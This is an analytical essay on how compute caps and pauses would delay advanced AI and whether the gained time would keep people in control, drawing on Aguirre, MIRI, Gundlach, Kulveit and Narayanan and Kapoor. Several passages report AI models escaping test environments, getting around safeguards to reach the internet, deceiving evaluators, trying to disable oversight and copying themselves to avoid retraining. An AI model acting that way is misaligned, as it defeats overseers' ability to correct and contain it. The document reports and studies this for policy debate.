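Nobody knows *K*, the factor by which effective compute must grow to reach advanced AI, so the estimates here use an assumed value of 10,000. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and better methods make training three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and advanced AI arrives in 3.4 years. If a cap freezes compute at today's level and methods keep improving at the same rate, advanced AI arrives in 8.4 years, a delay of five years. If improvement in methods also slows to 1.5-fold a year under the cap, it arrives in 22.7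 years, a delay of about 19 years.

The table below compares this freeze with the two proposed limits, assuming that today's largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column shows the case where progress in methods slows once the cap starts to restrict training.

| Cap on training | Delay if methods improve 6-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 3-fold, slowing to 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) | 1.1 years | 2.9 years | 11 years |
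| 10²⁶ FLOP (freeze) | 2.4 years | 5.0 years | 19 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | 5.0 years | 9.2 years | 31 years |

A cap delays advanced AI less when methods improve faster, because the improvements make up for more of the missing compute. In the first column, methods improve sixfold a year with or without a cap, so advanced AI would arrive in 2.7 years if nobody limited compute. If methods improved 60-fold a year, the top of the range of estimates given earlier, a freeze would delay advanced AI by less than eight months.

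Aguirre's cap gains less time than a freeze because compute could still grow tenfold before reaching it. The figures for MIRI's limit are probably too high, because developers could keep improving the large models they already have, within the limit on further training, rather than start again with small ones.

A freeze also gains less time if advanced AI is closer when it begins, which makes *K* smaller. If OpenAI meets its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now, and such a system counts as advanced AI, *K* is only about 30 on this trend. A freeze would then gain less than two years if methods kept improving threefold, or about seven if they slowed to 1.5-fold.

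### Whether methods improve without more compute

Whether the delay is five years or 19 depends entirely on how fast methods improve under a cap. The threefold rate is close to what Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared 230 language models from different years and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. But the models also grew enormously over those years, so it is hard to tell whether methods would have improved as much without the extra compute.

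Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to separate the two. They took a small language model, removed its modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same score. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

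Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continued up to the large models of 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much. Developers had also learned to divide compute better between the size of a model and the amount of data. This improvement and the switch from LSTMs to transformers account for 88% of the gains that they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts equally.

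Some new methods make training much more efficient even at a fixed level of compute, so the study doesn't show that a cap would stop 88% of progress in methods. If governments had frozen compute in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, the transformer would still have made training about 77 times as efficient at that level of compute, by the study's estimate. The freeze would only have kept that advantage from growing. Similarly, a new design could make a large difference under a cap as soon as somebody found it.

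But a cap would make such a design harder to find. Some of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers who cannot run large experiments may abandon those ideas. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow progress in methods, possibly by a lot.

The study's evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The largest model trained for it had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then.

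Other effects of a cap could speed up work on methods. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects companies that can no longer build bigger models to spend the money on making smaller ones better. He welcomes this as good for the industry, but it would also weaken his cap. Today's AI agents could help with the research, since a limit on training would not cover them.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as compute. Each country would punish people who worked on banned topics, such as more efficient ways to train general-purpose models. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, so inspectors who found a new technique would know that somebody had done banned research. MIRI's researchers admit that the rules would be hard to enforce against a few people with ordinary computers. They dislike restricting research but think a limit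 on compute would fail without it.

With a cap alone, methods would probably improve more slowly than they do now, but faster than 1.5-fold a year. If the cap halved their progress on a logarithmic scale, they would improve about 1.7-fold a year, and a freeze would cause a 13-year delay. If AI agents made up for the lost compute, the delay would be five years or less. A 19-year delay seems plausible only if governments also restrict research and most researchers comply.

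### Ways around the limit

A group could link many small clusters over the internet, each too small for inspectors to monitor. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such sets, worth $50 million at 2025 prices, could do it in about a week if the connections between them caused no delay. Even if slow connections wasted 90% of their capacity, they would finish in ten weeks. MIRI's draft bans both these networks and research into better ways of training across them, but inspectors would struggle to find a hundred small sites in different cities.

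Companies can also get more out of a trained model by having it reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first models trained to do this gained as much as they would have from ten times the training compute. If methods improve threefold a year, they would take about two years to produce a gain that size. Aguirre's speed limit would restrict such gains for a single system, but a company could divide a job among many systems, each within the limit. Regulators would have to decide when cooperating agents count as one system.

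A hidden data centre is the most serious risk in the long run. On the assumptions used above, training advanced AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with today's methods, which would take a secret site with 10,000 H100s about 3,000 years. If methods improved threefold a year for seven years, the site would then need only about a year and a half. If research limits had held progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would still need nearly 190 years. Inspectors can miss some chips as long as methods improve slowly, but rapid improvement would eventually require them to find almost all of them.

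### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Critics of a pause argue that chips would pile up during it and that companies would use them all as soon as it ended. Suppose governments freeze the size of training runs for five years, while chip production grows fast enough to support runs five times as large each year and methods improve threefold a year. When the freeze ends, a company can train a model with about 3,000 times as much compute as the last permitted one. In the example with a *K* of 10,000, that much compute, combined with the better methods, is more than enough to produce advanced AI.

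The five-year freeze would then have delayed advanced AI by only 1.6 years. Researchers would also have had no chance to study the intermediate models, some of which might have shown them what was going wrong. That outcome could be worse than steady progress, even though advanced AI would arrive later.

Chip production might not grow that fast under a cap, since companies buy many of their chips to train bigger models. But they would still want chips to run the models they have, so governments can't rely on a training cap to limit the supply.

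MIRI's draft addresses this by letting the council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. If the number of chips stayed constant during the five-year freeze and then grew at the old rate, advanced AI would arrive three years late instead of 1.6. Companies would also have to go back to increasing model size gradually, because the chips for a sudden jump would not exist.

Governments could also raise the cap in steps. If they let training compute grow fivefold a year after the freeze, AI progress would return to roughly its old pace without a jump, and inspectors could test each larger model before allowing the next. But this works only if the agreement holds until governments have finished raising the cap. If a major country suddenly withdrew, it could use all its chips at once.

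Governments could remove most of that danger by destroying the existing chips and closing the factories that make them. MIRI's researchers estimate that a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against proposing this step because it would take away the AI services people already use. Their draft agreement lets countries keep the chips and relies on inspectors to notice in time if one starts to misuse them.

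## Whether the time gained would keep people in control

Ten extra years before advanced AI would keep people in control only if something important changed in that time. Some people who want a delay hope for better alignment methods. Others think no method will ever work on superintelligence. Still others worry less about AI disobeying people than about companies and governments handing over their decisions to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the speed of development matters much.

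### Time for alignment research to catch up

The usual argument for delay is that it would give safety methods time to catch up with capabilities. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* holds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI capabilities a good deal, especially as systems approach the power to transform the world. Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" of alignment research rests on the same idea.

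The delay needed depends on how fast both kinds of research move. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at today's pace, and advanced AI is three years away. A seven-year halt would close the gap if safety research continued throughout. AI agents could change that figure a lot:

| Research that AI agents make twice as fast | Advanced AI arrives without a halt | Halt needed |
|---|---|---|
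| None | In 3 years | 7 years |
| Safety only | In 3 years | 2 years |
| Safety and capabilities | In 1.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Capabilities only | In 1.5 years | 8.5 years |

AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because AI agents do best at work that a computer can check. A program can check whether a new model scores higher on a coding test, but nobody has an equally clear test of how a model will behave in a situation it has never encountered. The models that METR tested also failed to design useful evaluations, though that is only one kind of safety research.

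No measure of progress in alignment is as well established as METR's time horizon, so nobody can say how many years the work needs. Researchers can measure reliability, a related quality. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose scoring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten is harder to supervise than one that always fails on the same tenth of tasks. If reliability keeps lagging behind accuracy as models improve, time alone isn't closing the gap between them.

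A halt would achieve much less if researchers needed more capable models to do their work. If half of the ten years' work required such models, researchers could finish only the other half during the halt. Governments would then do better to let capabilities rise in steps, with time for research at each step.

The halt also needs a condition for ending. Matthew Barnett, who wrote about indefinite pauses in 2023, doubts that anyone can prove a system safe, since an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law required proof, he thinks developers might fail to provide it for decades or even centuries, and a temporary pause would become permanent by default. A lower standard would avoid this, but legislators would have to decide how much doubt about a system's safety to accept.

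### What people did with earlier delays

Biologists used their 1974 pause to agree on safeguards, although much of the reassuring evidence came from later experiments. American officials used the 2025 pause on gain-of-function research less well, since their new policy was long overdue.

The pauses by AI companies in 2026 had mixed results. OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, but in September another of its models got around safeguards and reached the internet. A few weeks were evidently not enough to fix this kind of behaviour, though OpenAI found similar problems in GPT-6.1 Astra in time to shelve its release. Anthropic's security repairs make it harder to steal a model, or for a model to escape a test environment, but they don't change what the model tries to do.

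None of these pauses was long enough to show what a year or two of alignment research would achieve. A company could provide better evidence by running the same tests before and after a pause and publishing how often its models exceeded their permissions. Evaluators working inside the company could check that the tests had not become easier.

### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Aguirre doesn't think alignment research can catch up with superintelligence. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he allows that roughly human-level AI might be manageable, as clever people more or less are. For AI beyond that level, he asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose employees all work 100 times as fast as their boss, so that nobody could follow what they were doing.

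Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory which says, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible adjustments as the thing it controls has ways of varying. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. The fern could not direct the company even if the company's rules required it to do what the fern wanted.

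AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help to align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern trying to control General Motors through a chain of people. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of the company. Each step may seem to work, but the company will still serve the fern only as far as its leaders happen to care about ferns. If each of 12 handovers had an independent 95% chance of preserving the original aim, the chance that all 12 would preserve it is about 54%. The chain would be safer if people could detect a bad handover and go back.

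Ashby's law proves less than Aguirre suggests. A driver can control a car's thousands of parts with a wheel and two pedals because engineers built the rest of the control into the car. People could direct a superintelligence in a similar way if the systems between them and it did what people intended. Getting those systems to do so is the alignment problem, and the law does not show that this problem is unsolvable.

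Aguirre says only that his conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact". He sees some hope in AI built by entirely different methods, with safety properties that people could prove. A working example of such AI would count strongly against his view. So would experiments in which weaker overseers kept control of much stronger systems as the difference between them grew.

As evidence from existing AI, he cites tests in which models deceived evaluators, tried to disable oversight and copied themselves to avoid retraining. These tests show that a model can resist control, but they don't show that control is impossible, since the researchers noticed what the models were doing.

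In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman question whether greater intelligence would bring so much power. They argue that the world is too chaotic for very elaborate long-term plans to succeed, so people helped by AI tools could compete with an AI that has its own strategy. They cite Swedish army tests in which future heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. However, differences between people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

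They wrote their essay in the time of GPT-3 and relied partly on the limited success of reinforcement learning outside games. Reinforcement learning has since helped produce agents that can finish week-long tasks. But running a company or a country takes plans that last for years, so their main claim remains untested.

If Aguirre is right, a ten-year delay to superintelligence preserves control for only ten years. But he thinks developers of advanced AI could stop short of superintelligence if there were few of them and they were not racing each other. He takes some encouragement from the Cold War, when the superpowers agreed to reduce their arsenals after recognising that neither could win a nuclear war.

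### How people could lose control of obedient systems

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that better alignment would not remove. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people.

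Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideas have so far needed human followers, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea without human followers. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even while each AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would keep their spending power, but they would rely on the state for income while the state no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it protects people economically by weakening them politically.

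People might not notice the loss at first because they could be getting richer. If they start with all of an economy's income, and their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 2%. Later, AI businesses might outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities could become unaffordable.

The evidence is mostly historical. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, which shows how much the economy depends on them but not what would happen if it no longer needed them. The closest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes and tends to be less accountable to its citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, but it built its democratic institutions before it found oil. A delay could therefore be valuable if countries used it to strengthen elections, courts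 and public oversight before AI took over most work.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the process by measuring labour's share of income, AI's share of major corporate decisions, the money AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of laws. If labour's share stayed near 60% while AI became far more capable, the first step in the argument would be wrong. If that share collapsed but voters could still remove governments and take decisions back from AI, the later steps would be wrong.

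The change could begin while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such a team might win because it is faster, even if its work reflects values that people working alone would not have chosen.

*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A successful ban on training would interrupt it, but companies could still give more decisions to the models they already have. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest limits on use, such as human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on what AI systems may own. They expect these limits to be stopgaps, because companies would have strong reasons to evade them and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind.

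### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through familiar institutions. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they compare AI to electricity, which changed society profoundly but took time to spread. Developers must turn a model into useful products, people must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. This can take decades, as in air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous costs of not modernising it.

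They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so governments have many chances to intervene. They don't think recursive self-improvement would change this, because a better design would not by itself remove outside limits on what an AI system can do, such as a bank's refusal to give it access to an account. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

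Employment trends give some reason to think people would stay in control. Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising for radiologists, who once seemed likely to lose their work to AI. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish. But people can lose control before they lose their jobs. Aguirre describes managers who do little except click "yes, go ahead" because their AI systems give such good advice.

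The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during testing, which counts against the claim that risks arise at deployment. AI also spreads much faster inside the companies that build it than in hospitals or government offices, as OpenAI's growing use of coding agents suggests. If the greatest danger comes from AI that builds better AI, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

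A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security would have prevented Anthropic's break-ins, which began with a test environment left connected to the internet. Even so, two of the leading AI companies failed to keep models inside their tests. The evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be stronger if a developer had applied the known precautions properly and still lost control of a system. OpenAI's September incident may come closer to this, since the model got around existing safeguards.

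Their theory is hard to test with benchmarks. They write that a disappointing model should not make people more sympathetic to the theory, and a breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of it. But they also predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and people can check both predictions. An AI that raised a lot of money for charity would not disprove the second, because giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests.

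Narayanan and Kapoor's later work on reliability fits the same theory, since companies can't safely leave an unreliable agent unsupervised. They also concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that their original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be right but isn't evidence against the theory.

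### Keeping a ban for generations

If only a lasting ban can preserve control, governments would have to keep it in place for generations. Matthew Barnett argues that this would probably take a world government, and possibly a global police state. He points out that countries have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though most countries lose revenue to them. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more than a tax haven does.

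The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) similarly objects that every government and every computer company would have to comply with a pause, and that the major powers are unlikely to trust each other enough to do so or to welcome inspections. This overstates the problem for now, because very few companies can make the chips that a frontier model needs.

Falling costs could make the objection true later. Matthew Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, continued progress at that rate would cancel the increase within about a decade. Based on estimates of the brain's computing power, he thinks developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary businesses as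 well as large data centres. He adds that the distrust created by such surveillance could outlast the ban, just as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany.

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied past restraint for AI Impacts, replies with the example of nuclear power. Someone who learned in 1978 that the United States was about to stop building reactors for decades might have predicted a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, ordinary regulation helped make reactors unprofitable, and the rest of the economy kept growing. He expects progress in AI methods to slow dramatically under a long ban, as money and talented people move to other fields. He also thinks any institution, including a police state, survives only if each new generation believes in it.

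Their disagreement depends largely on how fast the cost of training advanced AI would fall under a ban. Suppose the cost is $1 billion when the ban begins, and large-scale surveillance becomes necessary once it falls to $1 million. The table shows how long that fall would take.

| Chip prices | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 19 years |
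| Stay the same | 6 years | 17 years | 72 years |

Ordinary enforcement could sustain the ban for a lifetime only if chips stopped getting cheaper and research on AI methods nearly stopped. Limits on American nuclear reactors did not face this problem, because reactors were not becoming easier to build in small spaces. Governments might also abandon the ban rather than accept the surveillance needed to keep it, which seems more likely than a world police state.

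Waiting is also risky. Peter Barnett argues that by the time governments decide AI is dangerous enough to restrain, they might no longer be able to.

### What a delay would cost

A long delay could postpone cures for diseases and a great deal of wealth. How much this matters depends on how much weight people alive today get relative to people born later. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a delay of more than 10 million years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. If humanity could flourish for billions of years, 10 million years would be less than 1% of that. Matthew Barnett objects that this reasoning treats people alive today as replaceable by people born later. Bostrom's argument also assumes that humanity's values would remain as good after such a long delay.

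The result is very different if only people alive today count. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. If advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. To save as many lives on average, that delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, and a ten-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7.5 points.

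If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, those figures would fall to 0.075 and 0.75 points. The lower figures are more plausible for the first years, because new treatments need trials and hospitals adopt them slowly. The calculation counts every death equally. It leaves out the benefits of greater wealth and any loss of control that kills nobody, such as the early stages of gradual disempowerment.

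Delay might also leave people exposed to dangers that AI could help them avoid. The writer Scott Alexander has estimated that if AI never arrives, the chance of death or severe decline within 100 years is more than 50%. Heninger thinks that figure is much too high. He takes pandemics, economic stagnation and threats to democracy seriously, but expects people to keep working on them without advanced AI.

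A ban could still allow specialised AI for medicine, as MIRI's draft treaty would. Some of the cures would then arrive during the delay, so fewer people would die waiting. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of the medical benefits would require advanced AI.
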